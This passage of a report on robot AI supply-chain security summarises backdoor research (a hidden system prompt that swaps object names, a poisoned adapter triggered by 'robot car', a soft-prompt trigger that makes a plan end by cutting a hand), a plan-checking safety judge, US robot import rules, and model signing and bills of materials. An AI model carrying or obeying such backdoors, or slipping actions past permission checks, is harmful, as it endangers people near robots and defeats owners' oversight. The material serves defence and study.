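### Vision services, adapters and prompts

An earlier attack, TrojanRobot, needed no access to the robot's own models. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in November 2024, and the researchers have since revised it. The attack targets robots in which a language model plans the task and a separate vision model finds the objects. The attacker supplies an extra module that sits between the two, perhaps by selling it as a service that helps warehouse robots find things. The module normally passes on the object names unchanged, but when the trigger, such as a yellow CD, is in view, it changes them so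 that the vision model finds the wrong object.

In one version, the researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model to do this. In the more effective version, they gave a large general-purpose model a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to every request. The prompt could make the model swap the objects' names, replace them all with one name so that nothing moved, or substitute a target the attacker chose. In simulators, these three attacks succeeded 86% to 90% of the time without reducing normal performance.

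On a real UR3e arm, success varied much more. The researchers tried 18 everyday tasks with four vision models:

| Vision model | Normal success, no backdoor | Swapped names | One repeated name | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35% | 17% | 33% | 19% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 31% | 24% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen-VL-Max-Latest | 80% | 48% | 74% | 76% |

The attacks worked best on the robots that could do their job. To carry out a malicious instruction, the arm has to find and grasp the right object, which it often failed to do with the two weaker vision models. The averages of 35% to 56% therefore understate the danger to a capable robot.

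Checking only the weights also won't detect the hidden prompt. The large model behind the service can be exactly the one its maker released, and the prompt stays on the attacker's server, where the robot's owner can't hash it.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tested a poisoned adapter that the robot's owner downloads and runs. The robot used a language model to turn instructions into JSON, a structured text format, and a ROS 2 program turned the JSON into wheel movements. The adapter's trigger was the phrase "robot car". When the user asked the robot car to move forward, the model produced a valid command to turn left.

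The study compared two ways of training the backdoor. In one, the model learned to give the wrong instruction in ordinary words, which the system then had to convert to JSON, and this did not reliably change the robot's movements. In the other, the model learned to write the wrong JSON directly, and the false command reached the wheels. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, the backdoored models responded to the trigger 83% of the time on average and handled more than 93% of normal instructions correctly.

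As a defence, a second language model compared each command with the user's request and blocked mismatches. This cut the attack success rate to 20%, but raised the time from instruction to movement from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. The check would barely fit between the warehouse planner's subtasks, which come about every ten seconds, and would be too slow for a policy that has to produce a new chunk of actions every second.

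A third group, at Binghamton University, put the backdoor in a soft prompt (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025, *MuTRAP*). A soft prompt is a short block of numbers, produced by training, that the robot sends to a language model ahead of each request. It adapts the model to one kind of robot without changing the model, which stays on a central server. The group assumed that the attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it, and cannot tamper with the server or the robot's hardware.

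The planner, tested with two trigger words on each of seven language models, produced the full harmful plan for 97.3% to 100% of triggered requests and safe plans for at least 99.4% of normal ones. The researchers also trained planners with up to 20 triggers, so that an attacker could change words to avoid suspicion. With 20 triggers picked by hand, unrelated words set off the attack 40.3% of the time, which an owner would soon notice. An automated search for better trigger words reduced that rate to 1.6%.

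After the attack, average success on six simulated household tasks rose slightly for all five models tested, but success on individual tasks changed far more, in both directions. With Llama-2-7B, for example, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who had a clean soft prompt might notice such differences, but one who received only the poisoned version would have nothing to compare it with.

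The team also ran the attack on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When the request to serve an apple ended with the made-up word "herical", the plan's last step was to cut the hand. Proof that the server ran the promised model would be accurate here but would not help, because the poison arrived with the robot's request.

### Checking the plan for harm

A model poisoned at its source still passes checks of origin, so an owner may do better to examine what the model produces. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same Binghamton group, describes a detector built for this purpose, a language model that acts as a safety judge.

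A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it. To catch such plans, PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. It then asks a language model to judge one action at a time, given the earlier actions and the current state of each object. If the model judges the action malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to a language model updates the state, so the cup is still recorded as containing bleach when the robot serves the coffee.

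To test detectors, researchers inserted 91 handwritten harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans. The harmful steps are consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

The researchers first tried a simpler detector, which reads the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. They tested six language models as the judge, and with each one, at least 90% of the flagged plans were harmful. But three of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, missed many harmful plans. The small GPT-4o-mini caught more than these larger models did, so size did not explain the difference. An owner who wants such a detector should therefore test its judge on known harmful plans.

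PROTEA needs a plan written as named actions, so it could check the warehouse planner's subtasks but not the policy's chunks of joint movements. It also needs an accurate description of the room and a judge that the owner can trust, since a judge from a hub could have a backdoor too.

### Excluding robots by country of origin

A government can also keep out suppliers it distrusts without inspecting their products. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and devices on this list cannot get it. The FCC's notice (2026) applies to robots from every foreign country, although news reports such as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) described a ban on Chinese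 humanoids and robot dogs. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that the industry widely understands China to be the target.

Another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), sets out the definition. The rule covers robots that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, and have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second and controlling software. It excludes industrial robots fixed in place, so it covers the warehouse robot's arm if the arm stands on a wheeled base but not if it is bolted to the floor.

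A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Makers of foreign-produced robots have until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for conditional approval.

The restriction applies to new models. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) says that owners can keep using their robots and shops can keep selling models the agency has already authorised. The restriction does not affect federal government purchases. A separate defence bill, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 July, would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

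The FCC acted on a finding by a group of government agencies, as the law requires. The agencies' reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security if the supply failed, and that networked robots could let hostile actors spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The Unitree flaws make the second concern reasonable. A manufacturer that controls the update service could also send out malicious software with a valid signature, which no check of origin would detect.

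Critics object to how much the FCC's rule covers. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* relays a report that the FCC may have banned new foreign robot vacuums by accident. Sidley disagrees because the agencies' evidence included a 2026 flaw in thousands of household robots, which makes an accident unlikely.

A more serious objection is that the incident appears to be the DJI authorisation flaw, which building the vacuums in an American factory would not have corrected. SharkNinja is an American company, and its vacuums had a similar flaw.

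The cost test also treats a Japanese or German motor the same as a Chinese one, which makes more sense for bringing factories home than for keeping out hostile suppliers. Applicants for conditional approval must state how many people they will hire and how much factory space they will add. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots?*, which supports the measure, calls it mainly a security action but acknowledges that it also works as industrial policy.

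The rule could have made existing robots less safe, because the FCC's general rules bar makers of listed equipment from modifying models already authorised, even to install a security patch. The agency has waived this ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers. If the waiver is not extended, makers could then lose the right to fix flaws in robots that people still use.

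The measure's definition of a robot's controlling software includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or on a remote computer, but the measure does not restrict models by origin. Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, so an American-built robot with a Chinese model is not covered. Applicants for conditional approval are asked where the onboard software comes from, so the Department of War can take that into account, but only for robots that need its approval.

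A US rule on internet-connected cars restricts certain software with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The robot rule has no such restriction, so the maker of a qualifying American robot can install a backdoored adapter from any country without breaking that rule.

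## What it means to say which model produced a plan

Knowing where a robot was built or who supplied its policy doesn't tell the warehouse owner which model produced a harmful movement. The owner first has to decide what "this model produced this plan" means, because people use that sentence to make several different claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

### The full statement

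A complete version reads: at time t, model configuration m, given instruction u and observation o, produced output a. As a formula:

a = f_m(u, o, r)

Here r is the set of random numbers used in the run. For the warehouse policy, u is the subtask, o is the camera images and joint positions, and a is the chunk of 50 actions. The configuration m covers everything that determines the model's behaviour: weights, adapters, number format, prompts, sampling settings and serving code. The time matters because a provider can change the configuration overnight and keep the same name.

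*LEAP* (2026) distinguishes three forms of output: an action chunk from a VLA model, a single tool call or piece of code from an agent, and a complete program from a code-writing model. According to *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), each action in a chunk for a typical arm is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

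An investigator may be able to repeat a run if all its inputs were recorded. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, replayed 20 simulated runs of π0.5 with the original images and starting noise, and the model reproduced the recorded actions exactly. A language model's output is harder to reproduce when the model runs on a busy server. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain that small differences in arithmetic between runs can change the text even when the random seed is fixed.

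Saying that a model produced a plan is also a claim about what happened, and the output alone can't establish that, since almost any competent planner could write "pick up the blue box". Rinberg and colleagues warn that some checks show only that a model could have written a text. A dishonest provider could generate the text some other way, run it through the promised model afterwards and hand over matching evidence.

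### Five separate claims

Someone who says that a plan came from a certain model may mean any of these:

- Sender: the message came from the holder of a particular key.
- Release: a particular file is the one the publisher released under a given name and version.
- Loading: the machine had that file in memory, with the stated settings, when it did the work.
- Computation: that configuration computed this output from this input.
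- Execution: the robot carried out the output.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, the planner's host may sign a subtask produced by a version of the planner that the host fine-tuned and the model's maker never released.

Publishers also mislabel files by accident. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a widely copied "standard" version of Pythia-2.8B, a research language model, held the same weights as a separate "deduped" version. The researchers noticed because they hashed every file and required all the hashes to differ.

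A robot may keep running an old model after the correct release has been installed. Suppose the warehouse's policy supplier publishes version 2 and the owner confirms that the file on the robot's disk has the right hash. If nobody has restarted the robot since the update, version 1 is still in memory and controlling the arm.

Loading the right model on a server doesn't guarantee that this server will handle the request. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The servers that should have handled those requests were configured as intended.

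Another fault in the same period affected the computation itself. A compiler bug could make the software drop the most probable next word, but only for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A customer's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service. Hashing the weights would not have detected the bug, because the weights were intact.

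Finally, the policy may compute a chunk that the robot never completes. If a worker steps into the arm's path after ten actions and the safety controller stops the arm, the log will contain 40 actions that the robot never performed.

Anyone who signs a record should therefore state which claim it supports. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory control, uses a fixed template for this. Each signed statement lists the values it links, the computation that ran, the output and the conclusion a checker may draw.

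### Three tests of sameness

All five claims assume that the owner can tell whether two models are the same. The strictest simple test compares hashes of the weights files. A broader test compares the full configurations, item by item. The loosest compares behaviour, for example by requiring

|S(m₁) − S(m₂)| ≤ ε

where S is the success rate on an agreed set of tasks and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The three tests disagree on many ordinary changes:

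| Change | Same weights file? | Same full configuration? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to fewer bits | No | No | Anything from nearly identical to total failure |
| Customer's adapter added | Yes, for the base model | No | Differs at least on the customer's tasks |
| System prompt changed | Yes | No | Often differs |
| Provider puts a new model behind a name | No | No | Unknown until someone tests it |
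| Service routes requests among models | Varies by request | Varies by request | Varies by request |
| Network split between robot and cloud | Each machine may hold only part | No | Should match, apart from rounding |
| Robot learns after delivery | Not if learning changes the weights | No | Meant to change |

A hash can also be too strict. If a supplier merges an adapter into the base weights, the new file has a new hash, but the model gives almost the same outputs as before. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a program that checks whether two models' calculations amount to the same mathematical function, even if their weights are arranged differently.

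### Rounding the same weights

Xu, Jin and colleagues measured how rounding affected four VLA models in 94,574 simulated attempts. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.0% of the time at its released precision and 98.5% with 8-bit weights. π0.5 failed every time when the team rounded both the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) to 4 bits.

A label such as "3-bit" doesn't identify a configuration either. Rounding software stores a scale factor for each group of weights. With one scale for each output of a layer, the 3-bit π0.5 succeeded in 0% or 20% of attempts, depending on the rounding formula. With one scale for every 64 or 128 weights, it succeeded in 96% to 99%.

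With another model, OpenVLA-OFT, reducing the weights to 3 bits cut success on long tasks from 92.5% to 8.0%. Leaving one of the 442 layers at its original precision raised it to 93.5%. That layer has 28,672 of the model's roughly 7.4 billion weights, so a record that gave only the average precision would not distinguish the two versions.

Records of a configuration can be wrong. In some early runs, missing code left activations in part of OpenVLA-OFT unrounded, so the model appeared to tolerate rounding much better than it does. π0.5 did worse when it executed 50 actions before taking a new observation instead of the intended 10. A full configuration has to include that number, although it is a setting in the control program rather than the model.

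Two versions of a model can behave alike in one test setting and differently in another. In *Quantize by Doing*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the precision of each part of π0.5 based on the model's success in simulation. The reduced-precision model scored 98.5% in simulation, against 99.0% at full precision. When they applied the same settings to a version fine-tuned for a real Franka arm, it failed all six trials, while the full-precision version succeeded in all six. Six trials is a small sample, but a split this complete would very rarely happen by chance.

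Rounding can also work well on real hardware. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports that a 2-bit version of π0.5 succeeded in 58 of 75 trials on a real arm, against 59 at full precision. The researchers had collected data from the 2-bit policy's own runs on that arm, which may explain why it did nearly as well. With only 75 trials each, the true success rates could still differ by more than ten percentage points. An owner who needs a tolerance of two points would have to run many more trials.

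### Changed prompts and hosted names

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers shorter to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic found that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality, and removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected. A company hosting a robot's planning model could make a similar change.

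Customers of a hosted model usually get a name rather than a hash. Google's documentation for the Gemini API, through which customers' programs use its models, describes several kinds of name. A "latest" name moves to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. Google may withdraw a "preview" model at similarly short notice. A "stable" name refers to a specific model, and Google recommends stable names for most finished products because these models "usually don't change".

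The documentation's example of a stable name is gemini-3.5-flash. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. Google announced this publicly and told developers to update their programs, but a customer who missed the announcement would keep sending the old name and receive answers from a different model. In March, Google had likewise announced the shutdown of gemini-3-pro-preview and pointed that name to version 3.1.

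Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner described earlier, has its own name, so the October change doesn't show that Google altered it. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists the name, the accepted inputs, the size limits and "Latest update July 2026", but no hash. Google released ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026 and shut down ER 1.5 sixteen days later. It released ER 2 on 30 July and gave users of ER 1.6 until the end of August. A warehouse that had spent months testing either earlier version would have had to switch within weeks.

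Each response can include some information about its origin. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has fields for the model version that generated the response and for a response identifier. The owner should save both, since a changed version string may be the only sign of a switch. However, the provider fills in these fields, and the customer cannot check them independently. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, returns "unknown-model-version" if the server doesn't supply a version.

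A routing service, which chooses a hosting provider for each request, adds another party. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models offered by many providers, using data from AI Ping, the routing service their team runs. Of the 29 providers listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Providers of the same model can differ in number format, safety filters and maximum input length, among other things. Routing cut the cost of using another model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8% compared with buying directly from its developer, so customers have a good reason to use routers.

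The team distinguishes claims about the exact weights, a named version and a model family. A log entry reading "Qwen3-32B" supports only a claim about the named version. The owner would also need the router's choice of provider for that request and evidence from that provider to identify the configuration.

### Robots that keep learning

Some robots are designed to change after delivery. ASPIRE, an Nvidia system, writes programs for new skills based on its own attempts and keeps those that pass tests. This raised its success on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%. The new programs are stored in a library, so a hash of the model's weights could stay the same while the robot's behaviour changes.

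*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which describes ASPIRE, proposes basing a learning robot's identity on its permissions instead of its weights. The operator writes a contract covering the robot's purpose, forbidden actions, authority, skills, permitted bodies, and who may update it. The hash of this contract is the robot's public identity. Software outside the model intercepts each proposed action and allows it only if its effects fall within the contract.

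The robot can learn within those limits, and each change goes into a signed log. If it needs more authority, another body or a new model supplier, the operator must sign a change to the contract, which gives the robot a new identity. Under this rule, the warehouse's planner could not move to another supplier without the owner's signature.

In a software test, the researchers tried 32 ways of getting a forbidden action past the check. A check that examined only the action's name let 75% through, while one that traced what the action did stopped them all. Those actions had a restricted format that the software could follow. Predicting the physical effects of a chunk of joint movements is harder, and Qin and colleagues say that checking arbitrary actions remains unsolved. They also know of no demonstration that applies this scheme to one robot throughout its working life.

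After an accident, the owner wants to know which model produced the plan, but the proposed contract's hash shows only which robot acted and what it was allowed to do. The robot may have had different weights on Monday and Friday under the same contract, and during a gradual update, two versions may be running under one name. The owner can keep a record of each version by saving the weights, skill library and memory after every change and logging their hashes. This is practical if the robot learns in nightly batches, but much less so if it updates itself continuously.

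### Which test suits which purpose

An accident investigator needs the full configuration, the inputs and the random numbers. A hash of the weights leaves out the prompt, the adapter and the number of actions executed per chunk, any of which may have caused the robot's movement. Identifying the model by similar behaviour is even less useful, because two policies with the same success rate can fail in different situations.

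A safety certifier cares mainly about behaviour, and may reasonably accept a new file that performs as well as the old one. But the Franka results show that simulation alone is a poor basis for that decision. The certifier should test on the actual type of robot and tie the certificate to the full configuration tested, so that after any change the certifier must decide whether to retest. The certifier should also compare each new version with the one originally certified, because if every update is allowed to lose two percentage points against the version before it, ten updates could lose twenty.

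Two models can pass the same tests and still be different. Qin and colleagues gave 24 questions about following rules to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, and got identical answers. This test would not have detected a supplier swapping one model for the other.

In an ownership dispute, a matching hash is good evidence of an exact copy, but a thief can avoid a match by changing a single weight. Fine-tuning changes the file, the configuration and often the behaviour, yet the result still derives from the original. *modelDNA* (2026) therefore sorts suspected copies by descent: exact copies, rounded copies, fine-tuned versions, merges of several models and more distant relatives. To prove that a modified copy was stolen, a company needs evidence of that descent, which none of the three tests provides.

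### Plans with several authors

Even with every configuration recorded, the warehouse owner may not find a single model responsible. The planner writes a subtask s, the policy turns it into a chunk c, and a safety filter may change the chunk before the robot executes command e:

s = f_planner(u, o₁, r₁)

c = f_policy(s, o₂, r₂)

e = g(c, o₃)

Each step has its own configuration and its own view of the scene. The filter g may be a simple speed limit or another neural network. If it changes the target to avoid a shelf, neither the planner nor the policy produced the final path. A human operator may write the original instruction u, approve the subtask, or take over the controls halfway through.

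People who write ordinary software also shape the plan. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can direct a robot by calling functions that a developer has written, so the developer's code can determine whether "place box" produces a gentle or a violent movement. A model may also finish its work long before the robot moves. *LEAP* describes a system in which AI coding agents write a control library that the robot later uses with no model running. The model that wrote the library helped produce the movement, but inspecting the running robot would not reveal that model.

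To narrow down the cause, the owner can replay the steps with the recorded inputs. If the policy produces the same harmful chunk from the recorded subtask but a safe one from a corrected subtask, the planner's wording contributed. If both chunks are harmful, the fault probably lies in the policy or in its camera input. If the chunk was safe but the executed command was not, the owner should check the filter, the operator's controls and anything else that can command the motors. The replay may still implicate more than one author. For example, the planner may have specified too high a speed and an engineer may have set the filter's limit too high.

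## Bills of materials and signed model files

To replay a harmful movement, the warehouse owner has to know which files the robot was running and who supplied them. A supplier can provide part of this information in a bill of materials, which lists what a product contains. The supplier can also sign the model files so that the robot can check them before loading them.

### From software lists to model lists

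A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and the relations between them. The warehouse robot's SBOM would include ROS 2, the program that runs the policy, and the libraries that program needs. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set the minimum contents of an SBOM: each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, along with the list's author and date. CISA and partners in several other countries issued a newer version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026.

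An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may list the library that loads the policy but omit the weights, which determine where the robot's arm goes. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets, adapters and training records.

Suppliers mostly use two formats. One is CycloneDX, which is maintained by OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 a formal standard. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains how to describe a model in this format. The supplier lists the model as a component, with each of its files as a part. A "pedigree" field names the models from which this one was derived. A "model card" covers the architecture, training method, datasets, test results and known limits, and the supplier can add the prompt templates.

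The other format, SPDX, is a Linux Foundation project that groups its fields into profiles. Its AI profile covers a model's type, limitations and energy use, and how the application uses the model. Its dataset profile covers a dataset's size and how it was collected and prepared. The first release candidate of version 3.1 came out in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the new version adds profiles for safety, hardware, services, supply chains and operations, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. These additions should let a robot maker describe the motor controllers and the policy in one document.

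OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced the next version of CycloneDX for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Each finding in a 2.0 document is to include its author, method, evidence and confidence level. This would help, because current bills of materials mix facts anyone can check with statements the reader must take on trust.

### An entry for the warehouse policy

Suppose the warehouse's policy supplier started from another company's base model, rounded it to 8 bits and added an adapter from a third company. A short CycloneDX entry could look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

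```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "warehouse-policy",
      "name": "warehouse-policy",
      "version": "2.0",
      "supplier": { "name": "Policy Supplier" },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "base-vla",
          "version": "1.3",
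          "supplier": { "name": "Base Model Lab" }
        }],
        "notes": "Weights rounded to 8 bits, one scale per 64 weights"
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "shelf-demos" }]
        }
      },
      "components": [
        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "base-vla-8bit.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5e1b...c09a" }]
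        },
        {
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "box-picking-adapter.safetensors",
          "supplier": { "name": "Adapter Maker" },
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a47d...12f6" }]
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "shelf-demos",
    "name": "Shelf-picking demonstrations",
    "version": "2026-05",
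    "supplier": { "name": "Policy Supplier" }
  }],
  "compositions": [{
    "aggregate": "complete",
    "assemblies": ["warehouse-policy"]
  }]
}
```

The owner can check the two hashes against the files on the robot, but the rest is harder to verify. The base weights were rounded, so they no longer match any hash that Base Model Lab published. The owner also has no simple way to tell from the weights whether the supplier trained only on the listed demonstrations. The last field is the supplier's own declaration that the list of parts is complete.

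The base model's training data is missing because a different company trained it. That company may have its own AIBOM, which a reader can look up using the model's identifier. The entry also leaves out how many actions the robot executes before it takes a new observation, a setting that changed the success rate of π0.5. The supplier could add this setting because CycloneDX accepts extra name-and-value pairs.

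Identifiers have to be precise enough to pick out a single file. OWASP gives the example of a Qwen3-8B repository that holds the same model rounded in several ways, from about 4 to 8 bits. The name "Qwen3-8B" could refer to any of these files, so OWASP builds each identifier from the repository's address, the exact revision and the file name.

Descriptive fields can be wrong and still pass an automated format check. The guide's sample entry for Qwen-7B, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, gives its training method as "supervised", but by the guide's own definitions, that kind of pretraining is "self-supervised". This error is harmless, but a false statement about where the data came from would also pass the check.

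### How a supplier signs a model

A model is usually a folder of files: weights in several pieces, settings, and the tables that turn text into tokens. Signing only the largest file would let an attacker change the others. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, the signing program therefore computes a hash of every file and writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash. It then signs the manifest. For files x₁ to xₙ at paths p₁ to pₙ:

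M = [(p₁, h(x₁)), …, (pₙ, h(xₙ))]

s = Sign(private key, M)

Here h is the hash function and s is the signature. Before loading the model, the robot checks s with the supplier's public key, hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with M. It should also refuse any file in the folder that isn't on the list, since an added script could run when the model loads. An intruder on the supplier's website could replace both the model and its published hash, but couldn't make a valid signature without the private key.

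The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common specification for signing model files, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who work at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF says the software handles models of any format and size. A supplier can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or the free signing service Sigstore.

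With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as work email, and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. A public log records the signature. The supplier has no long-lived key for a thief to steal, though someone who takes over the account can still sign.

The robot must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer. Anyone can sign a model under their own name, so a robot that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, gives a command for checking a model that includes the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it.

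An old version of a model also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can replace a repaired version with an earlier signed one that still has the flaw. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) lists this among the attacks on add-on skills for AI agents. The same attack would work on a robot policy, so the robot should refuse any version older than the one it last accepted, unless the owner approves the change.

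### Who has adopted signing

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. When another company fine-tunes one of these models for a warehouse, the weights change, so that company has to sign the result itself.

Google (2025) set out a plan to build the signing software into the upload process of model hubs and the programs developers use for training, so that signing would take no extra work. Some months later, the software was still labelled "Alpha" in its October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

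A signature on a hub protects the warehouse only if the robot checks it. To use OMS, a robot maker has to add the check to the program that loads the policy, store on each robot the identities of the signers it should trust, and decide what happens when a check fails. For an arm bolted to the floor, refusing to start is usually safe. If an update fails its check during a shift, the robot can keep using the last version that passed.

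### Signed records of how a model was made

A supplier's signature covers the finished files but not how the supplier made them. A signed build record documents part of that process. Build records usually use the in-toto format, in which each statement pairs a subject (a file identified by its hash) with a predicate (a claim about that file). ralphbean's proposal for the signing software, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that model signatures, bills of materials and build records can all take this form. They can then refer to the same file by the same hash.

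The common predicate for build records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of rules for recording how software is built. In the warehouse example, the server that trained the adapter would sign a statement that the file with hash a47d...12f6 came from a particular training script, base model and dataset. SLSA has three build levels. The first requires a build record, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the developers' scripts, so that a dishonest developer cannot easily forge a record.

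If the owner checks both signatures, a build record would reveal that an intruder had swapped the adapter after training, even if the intruder had stolen the supplier's release key. It would not reveal poisoned demonstrations, because the server would correctly record the hash of the poisoned dataset.

A model's provenance record is harder to confirm than a record for ordinary software. Other people can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and get an identical file. Repeating a training run can take weeks on expensive hardware, and small differences in arithmetic usually lead to different weights, so the owner has to trust the build service.

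SPDX has a profile for build records, with fields for the build's settings, start and end times and environment. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes support for signed provenance records as a goal for future releases of the OMS software.

### Trials of AIBOM schemes

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects in which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tried out AIBOMs. In the first, researchers designed a form with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. Many answers depended on publishers' statements that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat for many models.

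In the second, they completed the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on the laboratory's internal AI service. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. The team concluded that a form should mainly cover information someone can verify, and should accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also recommended separate questions for the developer, who knows the training data, and for the organisation that runs the model, which knows the serving software.

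The third pilot used a system called AIRS (AI Risk Scanning), which replaced most of the form-filling with automated tests. AIRS has 41 fields, including file hashes, adapters, number format and the results of tests on the running model. The researchers tried it on a 4-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The loading program blocked a file in the unsafe pickle format and a weights file in which the researchers had changed a single byte.

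AIRS was much less reliable at judging a model's history from its behaviour. One test measured the probability a model assigned to each text, looking for signs that the model had already been trained on it. In a trial with 30 examples, the test ranked a contaminated text above a clean one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nathanson and colleagues use such tests only to decide what to examine more closely.

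The AIRS team also compared its fields with the two standard formats. SPDX 3.0 matched well on identity and test results, but CycloneDX 1.6 hardly matched at all. This seems to understate CycloneDX's coverage, since the format has been able to describe models since version 1.5, and OWASP's later guide shows where to record two things the team found missing, rounding and adapters. AIRS covers only text models, so a VLA model would need new tests for camera images and movements.

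The numbers in the second evaluation look better but need explanation. In *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance* (January 2026), Radanliev, Santos and colleagues built software that creates an AIBOM automatically while a data analysis runs. They designed it for secure research computers that hold sensitive records such as health data, and one example predicts cancer outcomes.

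The team used the AIBOMs to rebuild the same software on four separate systems, compared the components' hashes, and reported 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" as its main result. The remaining 1.3% came mainly from operating-system libraries that the software fetched while running and that were missing from the original list. The 98.7% figure measures how well a list can recreate a software installation, not how often someone can prove which model produced a result.

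Of the matches the software reported between components and known vulnerabilities, 96.2% were correct (precision). It found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities (recall), and most misses came from undocumented dependencies or unclear version numbers. Analysts' time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

The team reports that its format remained compatible with CycloneDX, but the printed example gives the model's type as "ai-model" instead of CycloneDX's term, "machine-learning-model". The team's checking program accepts any text in that field, so it would not catch the mismatch, and other companies' tools might reject the file. A robot maker with dozens of suppliers would often encounter such mismatches.

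### Why few suppliers produce AIBOMs

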